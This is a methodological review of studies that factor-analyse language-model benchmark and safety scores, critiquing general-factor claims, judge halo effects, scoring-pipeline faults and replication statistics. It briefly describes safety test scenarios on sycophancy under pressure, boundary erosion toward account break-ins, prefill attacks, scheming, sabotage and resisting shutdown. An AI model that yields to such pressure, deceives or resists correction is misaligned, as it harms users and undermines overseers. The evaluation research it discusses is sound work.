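Hardy and colleagues recognised the lineage problem and tried to measure it. Their six benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions and include MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA, a set of hard maths problems and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Analysing all the questions at once was impractical, so the researchers drew 400 random samples and fitted six possible structures to each.

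Hardy and colleagues preferred a bifactor structure, in which a general factor affects every question and each benchmark also has its own factor, unrelated to the others. It scored 0.80 on the comparative fit index, compared with 0.70 for a single general factor and 0.31 for six unrelated benchmark factors. The very poor fit of the unrelated factors is strong evidence against independent abilities. The bifactor structure still falls well short of the usual threshold of 0.95, though they point out that such thresholds come from much smaller data sets.

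Other checks support the bifactor structure less clearly. Hardy and colleagues measured how often each structure gave a higher probability to a correct held-out answer than to an incorrect one. The typical figure was 91% for the bifactor structure, 87% for the single factor and 90% for the six unrelated factors, so including a general factor barely improved prediction. When the researchers reassigned questions to benchmarks at random, flexible structures still fitted well, so some of the fit must come from flexibility. They also note that bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data. Nobody has checked whether the same is true for language models.

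To find out where differences in scores come from, they divided the variance among four features and their combinations.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark (some tests are harder) | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type, such as chat model or merge | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The "contributor" grouping is based on the leaderboard's metadata and reflects which person or company submitted a model, how well they documented it, and whether it is still available. The 8.6% falls to 7.8% when the analysis allows for size. Both figures understate how much contributor matters in a factor analysis, because standardising the scores removes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Contributor's share of the remaining variance is 15% rather than 8.6%. Contributor is also the largest of the seven components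 that raise or lower a group of models on all six benchmarks at once, and this kind of variance produces a general factor.

A contributor effect may be real rather than an artefact, because one team may have better training data and build better models. But it means that part of the general factor reflects who made a model, and that a sample with many entries from a few contributors will misrepresent how scores vary elsewhere. Adjusting for contributors doesn't fully solve the lineage problem, because different contributors often fine-tune the same base model.

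Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changed with model size, controlling for contributor and deployment type. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the general factor rose by 1.05 units. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, which makes sense for a test of knowledge, while four of the other five changed by less than 0.1. Most of the improvement with size on this leaderboard is therefore in the general factor.

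The general factor was much less useful for identifying the best models. When models were ranked by it instead of by the published average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Whether the factor is a real ability

The first evidence for a real general ability is how common positive correlations between test scores are. They appear in HELM's older tasks, in current commercial rankings and across thousands of open models, and no plausible amount of sampling noise would produce them. Krakauer found positive correlations in all 28 pairs of tests with enough data. The correlations remain when the trend over time is removed, and they also appear among models released within months of each other.

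Some evidence also comes from tests that developers are unlikely to have trained for specifically, such as card sorting and finding tokens hidden in boxes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that models' average scores on its adapted psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. The result covers just ten models, though, and they came from different generations and price ranges, so large differences in overall quality could have produced much of the correlation.

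A factor that tracks model size may still reflect a general ability. Larger models may do better on every test because size improves that ability, much as a faster processor speeds up every program. If so, the factor should track size, and controlling for size would also remove the effect of the ability.

Alternatively, scale may improve many separate skills at once. A larger model can store more facts, more programming idioms and more ways of solving equations without a single ability linking them. Developers also train on similar text from the internet and aim for the same benchmarks. Krakauer recounts that Ilić and Gignac preferred the term general *achievement*, because the tests seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

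Scores on different tests can correlate even if there is no general ability behind them. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because each draws on a sample of many small abilities, and the samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Two tests will share about 360 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. With twelve such tests, the first component would account for 63% of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found with twelve real tests.

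The surveys support scale and shared training more strongly than a single ability as the explanation for correlated scores, mainly because the general factor closely follows model size and its strength depends on which models are included. They can't settle the question, but adding an unusual benchmark, as Epoch AI suggests, would help. If the correlations come from overlapping skills, generally strong models should have a smaller advantage on the new benchmark the less content it shares with the others. For a fair comparison, the models should be similar in size, release date and cost, with one from each family.

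## Surveys of behaviour and safety scores across models

Most capability tests have an answer key, but many behaviour tests rely on a judge. Scores for different behaviours can correlate because the tests share a judge, a scenario style or the software that parses the answers. More capable models also do better on many safety tests, so scores on these tests can correlate even if the tests measure nothing else in common.

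### One factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden based their general alignment factor on 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming (covertly pursuing other goals). Many scenarios put the model under pressure. In one, a user wants help with the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user mentions Uber's early losses. If it objects again, the user claims to have raised $2 million before. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

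The first component is far too large to be noise, but it is less certain that there is only one factor. The second component had an eigenvalue of 2.9, well below the 4 or so needed to pass parallel analysis. However, the first component had left little variance for it, and noise around a single factor with the published loadings would give a second eigenvalue of roughly 2.5, so a smaller second factor remains possible.

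Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.11), but a correlation of that size across 24 models is well within the range that noise produces, so it gives little support to any interpretation. Petrova and Burden take the loading to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves, but under their scoring rule it would mean the reverse. A model gets 5 for supporting a kill switch and 1 for arguing against it, so a high score means little self-preservation. A negative loading would then mean that models with better general scores were slightly less willing to accept being shut down.

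### Cronbach's α

Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's α of 0.978, and conclude that the 37 behaviours "reliably measure a common construct". α is a measure of internal consistency. For *p* standardised tests with an average correlation of *r̄*,

α = *p* × *r̄* / (1 + (*p* − 1) × *r̄*)

For 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.54, α is 19.98/20.44, or 0.978. The published α therefore adds no information beyond those two numbers. The same average also guarantees a large first component. α, the first component's share and the mostly positive correlations all largely reflect the high average correlation, though Petrova and Burden treat them as converging evidence.

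α estimates how closely the models' total scores would match their totals on another 37 behaviours of the same kind. That is useful to someone ranking models, but a total can be consistent without measuring one thing. Suppose the battery consists of two unrelated blocks, one of 18 behaviours and one of 19. Within each block every correlation is 0.54, and between the blocks every correlation is zero. Of the 666 pairs, 324 lie within a block, so the average correlation is 0.54 × 324/666, or 0.26, and α is

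37 × 0.263 / (1 + 36 × 0.263) ≈ 0.93

Many researchers would call that α excellent, although a model's position on one block doesn't predict its position on the other. The eigenvalues would show the two separate blocks, since the first two would be nearly equal, at 10.7 and 10.2. Even very weak correlations give a respectable α if the battery is long enough. Thirty-seven behaviours with an average correlation of 0.1 would have an α of 0.80.

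α also rises with any influence that the scores share, wherever it comes from. If the judge likes one model's style and marks it up on everything, the marks become more consistent and α goes up.

### One judge for every behaviour

Psychologists call this a halo effect: a rater forms an overall impression and lets it colour every separate rating. A small halo can matter a great deal here because each behaviour's score is an average over about 24 scenarios. Suppose the models don't differ in conduct at all. The judge's taste in style accounts for 5% of the variance in individual marks, and the other 95% varies independently from scenario to scenario. Averaging over 24 scenarios shrinks that 95% to about 4% of the original variance, but leaves the 5% intact, because the judge's taste is the same every time. Any two behaviours will then correlate at

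0.05 / (0.05 + 0.04) ≈ 0.56

which is about the average that Petrova and Burden found.

To check the judge, human raters scored fifty transcripts, with five raters for each, and the judge's marks correlated at 0.84 with the raters' average. That is good agreement, but it could easily coexist with a 5% halo effect. The judge and the raters also disagreed about the reasons for their marks. When both ticked the faults they saw in each conversation, their choices had an F1 score of just 0.11, where 1 means identical choices. For good points, the F1 score was 0.69. Judges who form an overall impression first and find reasons later would produce this pattern, but so would badly worded criteria or a confusing form, as Petrova and Burden point out.

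A second check used about 450 transcripts and two more judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. Claude scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, GPT-5.2 scored them 0.39 higher, and Gemini scored them 0.35 higher. This is strong evidence that Claude wasn't favouring its own family. It doesn't rule out a bias common to all three judges, perhaps towards careful and articulate refusals, which the human raters might also share.

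The halo is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would have to create a 1.74-point gap between the best and worst models and mislead both people and three companies' judges in the same way. The results for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, are also evidence against it. Scores ranged from 1.80 to 4.76, leaving plenty of variation for a halo to influence, and the same judge marked them, yet they loaded at only 0.49 on the general factor. The low loadings for evaluation awareness (0.37) and corrigibility (0.47) are less informative, because nearly every model did well on those and noise makes up more of the remaining differences.

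The extra judges covered about 2% of the 21,696 conversations, too few to repeat the factor analysis. A proper test would have one judge score half the behaviours and a second judge score the rest, then use only the correlations between the two halves, because a bias peculiar to one judge can't contribute to them. If they averaged close to 0.54, the judge would no longer be a plausible explanation for the correlations among behaviours.

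### Scenarios that test the same thing

Changing the judge wouldn't remove correlations caused by overlapping scenarios. The battery has separate scores for deception, deception resistance, strategic deception, honesty and lying by omission. It also has two each for privacy, autonomy and long-horizon sabotage. Deception and strategic deception correlate at 0.93, but this is little evidence of how models' behaviour is organised, because the two scores cover much the same behaviour.

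A shared format may raise the correlation between two behaviours more than a shared subject does. Four of the five highest correlations are between behaviours from different categories, such as boundary erosion with deception (0.94) and goal stability with coercive persuasion (0.93). A typical boundary-erosion scenario starts with innocent advice about passwords and gradually moves towards breaking into someone else's account. The sycophancy scenario about the failing business escalates in a similar way. A model that gives in when a user persists will do badly on both, whatever it has learned about security or honesty.

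In that case the general factor would be partly a measure of firmness. Firmness is a real and valuable property, but it is narrower than alignment and wouldn't predict how a model behaves when no user is pressuring it. The lower loadings for prefill attacks, instruction hierarchy (0.43) and safe use of tools (0.58) fit this explanation, since these tests depend on something besides resisting a persistent user. Petrova and Burden could check it with their existing data by scoring single-turn and multi-turn conversations separately. If firmness is the cause, correlations should be much weaker among the single-turn scores.

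### Software that misreads the answers

The program that turns replies into scores is another shared influence on scores, even on tests with an answer key. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (23 tasks in total) by running ten models on them. They found 15 kinds of fault, some of which changed a score by more than 80 percentage points. On one benchmark, the limit of five tokens (word fragments) per answer was too low for GPT-5.4's server, which returned an error message to every question. The program searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a workable limit, the model scored 81.4%.

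That fault affected one model on one benchmark, so it would make the benchmark look less related to the others. A model that formats its answers badly everywhere makes the benchmarks look more related to each other. Google's Gemma-4 scored 4% on one benchmark and 9.5% on another. On a task that links software flaws to their causes, the program could read only two of its 1,000 answers. Under a standardised procedure, Gemma-4 scored 78.3% instead of 9.5% on the second benchmark, and 70.9% on the software-flaw task.

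A single such model can create a general factor that doesn't reflect the models' knowledge of security. Suppose nine models average 80% on every task, with a standard deviation of 10 points and no correlation between tasks. A tenth scores 5% on everything because the program can't read its replies. Differences among the first nine contribute 90 to the variance of each task. The tenth model's distance from them adds 506 to that variance and to the covariance of each pair of tasks. Every pair will therefore correlate at 506/596, or 0.85, and with 23 tasks the first component will capture 86% of the variance.

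Berriche and colleagues report an even larger first component, at 95.25%, and conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension. Their description of the calculation suggests that the component instead reflects how similarly the tasks rank in difficulty across the ten models. Their table had a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns. This subtracts each model's average score, which removes the overall difference between strong and weak models. For example, if a strong model scores 90, 60 and 20 on three tasks and a weak one scores 70, 40 and 5, their standardised columns are almost identical, because both models do best on the first task and worst on the third.

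The rest of the audit also fits this interpretation better. If one component captured 95% of the variance across 23 tasks, a typical pair of tasks would correlate at about 0.95 and would normally put about 40 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. Yet two tasks on rating the severity of a vulnerability agreed on only about 29 pairs, and two on identifying who carried out an attack agreed on about 28. Repeating the analysis with the models as rows would show which interpretation is correct.

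The standardised procedure changed the rank of nine of the ten models by at least three places on at least one benchmark. It uses one language model to read the answers, which fixes most formatting errors but introduces another shared judge. An analyst looking for groups of tests would do better to score the answers in two unrelated ways and trust only the groups that appear in both. The same check would help assess the third factor in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which is based on two benchmarks scored by string match.

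### Capability as a confound

Even accurately scored safety tests may correlate because they all depend on capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and used each model's position on the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then correlated that score with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher always meant safer.

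| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
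| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks were at least as strongly correlated with capability as two capability benchmarks typically were with each other.

Correlations like these can group safety tests that have nothing else in common. If capability is all that connects ETHICS and TruthfulQA, they should still correlate at about 0.66 (0.82 × 0.81), and an analyst might mistake this for a factor of moral understanding. On the same assumption, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test should correlate at about −0.54, although both are supposed to concern telling the truth. Even the choice of formula can move a test from one group to another. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or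 how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. Root mean squared calibration error correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.20, while the Brier score correlated with it at 0.96 because the Brier formula also rewards correct answers.

The tests whose scores correlated with capability mostly measured what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measured what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring. Their low correlations for bias are also imprecise. With 26 models, the correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

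Petrova and Burden measured the correlation between capability and their own factor. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was 0.72, so capability would account for 52% of the factor's variance, although with sampling error the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. A general factor would probably remain after correcting for capability. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, removing capability's effect lowers their average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36, and a first component would still capture about 38% of the remaining variance. If capability's share were 78%, the first component would still capture about 23%, compared with roughly 15% from noise.

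The relation between capability and behaviour may also change as developers change their training. In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic. In Petrova and Burden's battery, resistance to sycophancy loaded at 0.89 on a factor that rose with capability. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but developers that once rewarded agreeable answers may since have trained against them. An adjustment based on older models could be wrong for newer ones.

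Whether to adjust safety scores for capability depends on the question. A capable model may be safer because it notices where a series of questions about passwords is leading. Someone choosing a model to deploy should count that in its favour, but someone asking whether safety training worked should adjust for that effect.

The companies differ in more than capability. Based on the published averages, a model's developer accounts for about 85% of the variance in overall alignment scores, whereas nine arbitrary groups of the same sizes would account for about 35%. Anthropic's three models all ranked in the top four, and Mistral's three ranked last. If the general factor largely reflects which companies invested most in training their models to behave well, the survey has closer to nine independent observations than 24.

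### Traits from agents' actions

Researchers can avoid judges' marks by counting what models do. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 trajectories from 80 models. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of an AI agent working on a task, such as repairing software or searching the web. For each trajectory, they calculated 318 features, 211 describing the agent's actions and 107 describing its choice of words.

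An agent's behaviour also depends on its task and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues fitted the equation

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the task and harness effects. The equation includes a model effect because a harness used mostly by one model would otherwise absorb that model's habits. It assumes, however, that a harness changes every model's behaviour by the same amount.

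They then applied three filters. The first kept the 179 features that were stable across different trajectories on one kind of task. The second kept the 118 of these on which models stayed in roughly the same order from one kind of task to another. The third kept the 79 for which at least 10% of the variance was between models. Factor analysis of these 79 features gave two factors for actions and four for language.

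| Factor | What raises a model's score | Share of variance | Average congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating plans in many steps | 43% of action features | 0.99 |
| Deliberate | Analysing in many steps | 35% of action features | 0.99 |
| Talkative | Full sentences instead of terse notes | 28% of language features | 0.97 |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please" | 19% of language features | 0.97 |
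| Energetic | Remarks such as "let me check" | 17% of language features | 0.93 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "always" | 7% of language features | 0.91 |

The last column comes from repeating the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The congruence coefficient is the cosine between the old and new loadings, and by convention a value of 0.95 or more means that the factors are the same. The repeated analyses rule out one kind of task as the source of the planful and deliberate factors. The test is lenient, though, because each repetition kept most of the data. Leaving out the tasks with graphical interfaces removed only 180 trajectories. When the researchers left out software engineering, the largest category, the four language factors became six.

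### Features that must correlate

Many of the features in the action factors are calculated from the same counts, which is a more basic problem that leaving out tasks can't reveal. One feature is the share of an agent's actions that are planning. Three more are that share in the early, middle and late thirds of the trajectory, so the overall share is roughly their average. Others are transitions, such as the probability that a step containing evaluation is followed by a step containing planning.

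Suppose one agent plans in 20% of its steps and another in 60%, both at random. The first will plan after about 20% of the steps that contain evaluation and the second after about 60%, and the same rates will hold after reflection, decisions or anything else. Across many such agents, the rates of transition into planning will correlate almost perfectly with each other and with the overall share of planning, even though no agent is more likely to plan after one behaviour than after another.

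Of the 31 action features that passed the filters, ten are shares of planning or transitions into it, and nine are shares of reasoning or transitions into it. If the features within each set correlate at 0.9 and the two sets are unrelated, these 19 features alone will produce two factors that capture 56% of the variance of all 31. The loadings in Zhao and colleagues' analysis follow this division closely. All ten planning features load more strongly on the planful factor, and eight of the nine reasoning features load more strongly on the deliberate factor. Shares of different actions must add up to 100%, so a model that plans more has less room for executing commands or retrieving information, and those features do load negatively.

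The features that failed the filters strengthen this suspicion. Of the original 211 features, 45 measured how much more often two kinds of action occur in the same step than their frequencies would predict, and another 20 measured whether an action tends to come early or late in a trajectory. These 65 features depend much less on how often the agent does something, and none of them passed. The factor analysis therefore gives little reason to believe that a planful agent "returns to planning after each evaluation", as Zhao and colleagues describe it. The researchers could check by simulating agents that choose actions at random, at the rates of the real models, and analysing the simulated trajectories in the same way. If the two factors reappeared, they would be a consequence of how the researchers built the features.

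The rates may still be genuine traits. The share of planning had a split-half reliability of 0.96, and models' shares on one kind of task correlated at 0.52 on average with their shares on another. This evidence comes from the filters and doesn't depend on finding a factor.

Overlap also affects the language factors. The researchers used LIWC-22, a program that counts words in nested categories. A single "we" counts towards five of the 48 language features that passed: "we", personal pronouns, all pronouns, function words and affiliation.

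### Labels, names and self-reports

The action counts still depend on a judge, because a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each action. In a sample of 56 steps, it found planning in 22 and reasoning in 18, whereas a person found them in 11 and 8. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The planful and deliberate factors both depend on these labels. High reliability doesn't show that the labels are correct, because an annotator can consistently mistake a chatty phrase for a plan. The sample is small, so it would be worth having several people label a few hundred more steps.

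The absolutist factor is also doubtful because three models (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B) account for nearly half of its variance. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the results, once with a date in its name and once without. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on the other five factors, but on absolutism one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. If they are the same model, the adjustment for task and harness failed to remove something that affects the absolutism score more than the model does.

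Zhao and colleagues also compared the six factors with models' answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality. The correlations had an average size of 0.11. The published p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, for which unrelated scores would give an average of about 0.10. Even seemingly similar pairs were unrelated, such as extraversion and the energetic factor, at 0.07. The researchers interpret this as a gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. But the mismatch could equally come from how the factors were named, since writing "great, let me check" while repairing software may have little to do with extraversion.

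## Replication: whether the same grouping returns

A chance grouping should disappear in a fresh sample, so researchers often repeat an analysis to see whether the same factors or clusters come back. A successful repetition rules out different explanations depending on what they changed. The table lists the common kinds of replication, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What changes | What a match can rule out | What could still explain the match |
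|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same models | Randomness in the replies | Chance resemblances among these models |
| Random subsets of the models | Reliance on one or two models | Families of related models |
| Whole developer families | Reliance on one developer | Chance resemblances among the remaining models |
| Models from new families | Chance resemblances among the first models | The tests or the judge |
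| Tests or answer format | Quirks of particular questions | The judge |
| Judge | One judge's taste | Biases that judges share |
| Research team | One team's prompts, software and analysis | Whatever both teams have in common |

Bootstrapping belongs in the second row. The analyst draws a new sample from the existing models with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. Repeating the analysis on many such samples shows how much the result depends on particular models, but every sample reuses the original scores, including any bias from the judge. Chance correlations in those scores also carry over. Among 37 unrelated behaviours in 24 models, at least one pair usually correlates above 0.6 by chance. If the analyst picks out that pair and bootstraps it, most samples will give a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.8, although the true value is zero.

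### The congruence coefficient

To compare factors from two analyses, researchers usually calculate Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ. If a test's loading is *a* in the first analysis and *b* in the second, then

φ = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where each sum runs over all the tests. Suppose three tests load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in one sample and at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 in another. The top of the fraction is 1.14 and the bottom is 1.15, so φ is 0.99. If the second set were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, φ would be 0.57. Besides the 0.95 threshold for treating two factors as the same, researchers use a looser one of 0.85 for factors that are fairly similar.

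These thresholds are far too lenient when all the loadings are positive. If two unrelated columns of loadings are each spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, the average loading is 0.65 and the average squared loading is 0.443, so φ will be about 0.65² / 0.443, or 0.95. The columns pass the test for being the same factor, even though all they share is that their loadings are positive and moderate in size.

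General factors are especially prone to this. For Petrova and Burden's factor, the published eigenvalue and average correlation imply that randomly reassigning the 37 loadings to different behaviours would give a φ of about 0.91 with the original. A φ of 0.91 in a new study would show that most behaviours again rose and fell together, which the average correlation already shows, but not that the same behaviours were again the strongest or weakest indicators.

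The remedy is to shuffle one column many times, calculate φ each time, and check whether the real φ is higher than nearly all the shuffled values. In the example above, with ten tests, about one shuffle in twenty would give a φ of 0.98 or more, so the real φ would have to be higher than that. Shuffling is less important for factors with a few strong loadings and many near zero, because a shuffled column will rarely match. Like parallel analysis, shuffling rules out coincidence but not artefacts.

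### A questionnaire written for language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports several kinds of replication. Contreras wrote 240 statements about habits typical of language models, whereas most earlier questionnaires for models came from human psychology. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each of 25 models, from 17 developers, rated its agreement with every statement 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. Factor analysis gave five factors, called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

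| What changed | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Runs 16–30 instead of runs 1–15 | φ from 0.957 to 0.976 |
| Google's three models removed | Lowest φ 0.839 |
| Anthropic's three models removed | Lowest φ 0.806 |
| OpenAI's four models removed | Lowest φ 0.611 |
| Scenarios instead of statements | Average correlation −0.07 |
| Human ratings of behaviour instead of self-report | Average correlation 0.09 |

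The first row is much weaker evidence than one would expect from its φ. Even if the 240 statements were unrelated across language models in general, about 1,400 of the 28,680 pairs of statements would correlate more strongly than 0.40 by chance in any sample of 25 models. Each model answers consistently, so the same chance correlations would appear in both halves of the runs. The models' factor scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more, so the second half is almost a copy of the first.

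Another check replaces each model's first 15 answers with their average and repeats the factor analysis. φ was at least 0.990 for every factor, which shows that randomness between runs didn't create the factors. Contreras regards this check as the best safeguard against overfitting to these 25 models, but it reuses the same models and answers, so it can't detect coincidences among those models.

Removing families is a better test, but the refitted analysis shares most of its data with the original. If a factor's loadings were pure noise, and the remaining models kept their positions on the factor, removing a share *d* of the models could still leave a φ of about √(1 − *d*). That is 0.98 for one model out of 25 and 0.92 for four. Thirteen of the 17 developers contributed a single model, so most of the removals were almost certain to show high agreement. Contreras also rotated each new solution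 to match the original as closely as possible. This keeps a harmless change of axes from looking like a change in structure, but it also favours agreement.

The drop to 0.611 was for the verbosity factor, and GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, probably caused much of it. It scored 3.72 standard deviations below average on verbosity and accounts for 58% of that factor's variance across the 25 models. Removing OpenAI's models therefore leaves little of the original factor to recover. Removing GPT-5.4 Nano alone would show whether it was responsible.

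The factors also did not carry over to a different format. Contreras wrote 60 scenarios on the same topics, and the model chose one of four responses to each. Models that scored high on a topic's statements were no more likely to score high on its scenarios. Five scenarios per topic may be too few for a reliable score, but if both formats measured the same traits, the correlation between them should at least have been positive on average.

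To compare self-reports with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The people and the judges agreed moderately about how the 25 models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People and judges agreed on this trait best (0.63), yet self-reported guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

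Verbosity seems to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-report and human ratings, but this correlation again depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano. The scores published for each model give a slightly lower correlation of 0.35, which falls to about 0.11 without GPT-5.4 Nano.

The choice of rater mattered too. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges and 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for comparing five factors. If the difference is real, a researcher who used only language-model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

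### Eight skills and the removal tests

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, scored 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they called skills, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors by Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors capture 85% of the variance. They then removed a random 30% of the models, five times, and each of the 44 tasks in turn.

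The main measure of change was the angle between the old and new factors, where 0° means no change and φ is the cosine of the angle. Removing models rotated the factors by less than 14°, or a φ above 0.97. Noise alone could have produced a φ of up to about √0.7, or 0.84, so this is reasonable evidence that sampling noise did not create the factors as a set. Removing one task rotated them by at most 2.4°, which is unsurprising because 43 of the 44 tasks stayed the same.

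Neither test accounts for models from the same family being related. The 60 models came from 24 families, and removing 18 models at random leaves most families with at least one member. A family of three has about a 2% chance of losing every member. If the models in a few families share an unusual combination of strengths, the resulting factor will survive nearly every random removal. Maimon and colleagues could check for this by removing whole families, as Contreras did.

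The same judge, DeepSeek-R1, also scored all 19 tasks that required written answers, while the other 25 were classification tasks with standard scoring. Eight of the nine main tasks for general language understanding are classification or multiple-choice tasks, whereas long-document comprehension consists of reading and summarising tasks, several of which require written answers. The division between those two skills may therefore partly reflect how the researchers scored the tasks. Using a second judge for the written answers would help to separate a real difference in skill from an effect of the scoring.

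Maimon and colleagues interpret stability inconsistently. Removing tasks or models had little effect on their factors, and again had little effect when they repeated the analysis with principal components. They count stability in favour of the factors but treat it as a weakness of principal components, which they say are insensitive because they follow broad directions of variance. The same criticism could apply to the factors. The two methods also disagreed on the same scores, with φ between 0.29 and 0.93, so changing the method altered some skills far more than removing 18 models did.

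Some of the eight skills are also much weaker than others. Social and ethical judgment has no loading stronger than 0.38. It combines toxic-comment detection and a general knowledge test with negative loadings for news summarisation. A small angle for the whole set of factors gives little assurance that a factor like this would return among new models.

### What fit indices measure

Confirmatory factor analysis can test a grouping more directly, by comparing the correlations that the specified factors imply with the actual ones. A statistic called χ² (chi-squared) measures the total misfit. If the model is correct, χ² will be close to its degrees of freedom, *df*, which is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities estimated to match them. Two popular indices use the excess:

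CFI = 1 − (χ²model − *df*model) / (χ²baseline − *df*baseline)

RMSEA = √((χ²model − *df*model) / (*df*model × (*n* − 1)))

The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of misfit that the factors remove from a baseline model in which all the tests are unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between an actual correlation and the implied one. The customary thresholds are at least 0.95 for CFI, at most 0.06 for RMSEA, and at most 0.08 for SRMR.

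CFI and RMSEA can disagree sharply. Suppose 100 AI models take four tests, the baseline has a χ² of 206 with 6 degrees of freedom, and a one-factor model has a χ² of 22 with 2. CFI is 1 − 20/200, or 0.90, which is close to acceptable. RMSEA is √(20/198), or 0.32, which is a very poor fit. The opposite happened with the 100 statements that Contreras kept for the five factors. RMSEA was 0.072, not far from its threshold, but CFI was only 0.646, even though the model allowed every statement to load on every factor. When each statement could load only on its own factor, CFI fell to 0.528.

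Contreras points out that CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor rises. With only the four best statements for each factor, the flexible model reached a CFI of 0.943, but choosing the best statements makes a good fit more likely.

New data normally solve this problem, but the second half of the runs, on which Contreras estimated fit, came from the same 25 models as the first. Any coincidence in those models that suggested the factors would also improve their fit in the second half, so a good fit would have confirmed little. The poor fit is more informative, because the factors failed an easy test. Contreras gives φ priority over fit, but φ between two sets of runs was an even easier test.

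Contreras also chose the number of factors using these models. The plan was to use parallel analysis, but it suggested 19 factors, so the study compared solutions with five to nine and chose five. Five was the smallest number compared, so three or four might have done better.

### Whether runs of one model are a population

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, asked whether human personality factors reappear in models' answers. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected 401 replies from each of three GPT models. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, uses ten items to measure each of six traits, including honesty-humility and extraversion. The other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

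In the human data, the six-factor model had a mediocre fit, with a CFI of 0.75, but exploratory analysis gave mostly recognisable traits. For GPT-3.5, the confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so factor analysis could not be run. On the dark traits, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers had too little in common to justify looking for factors.

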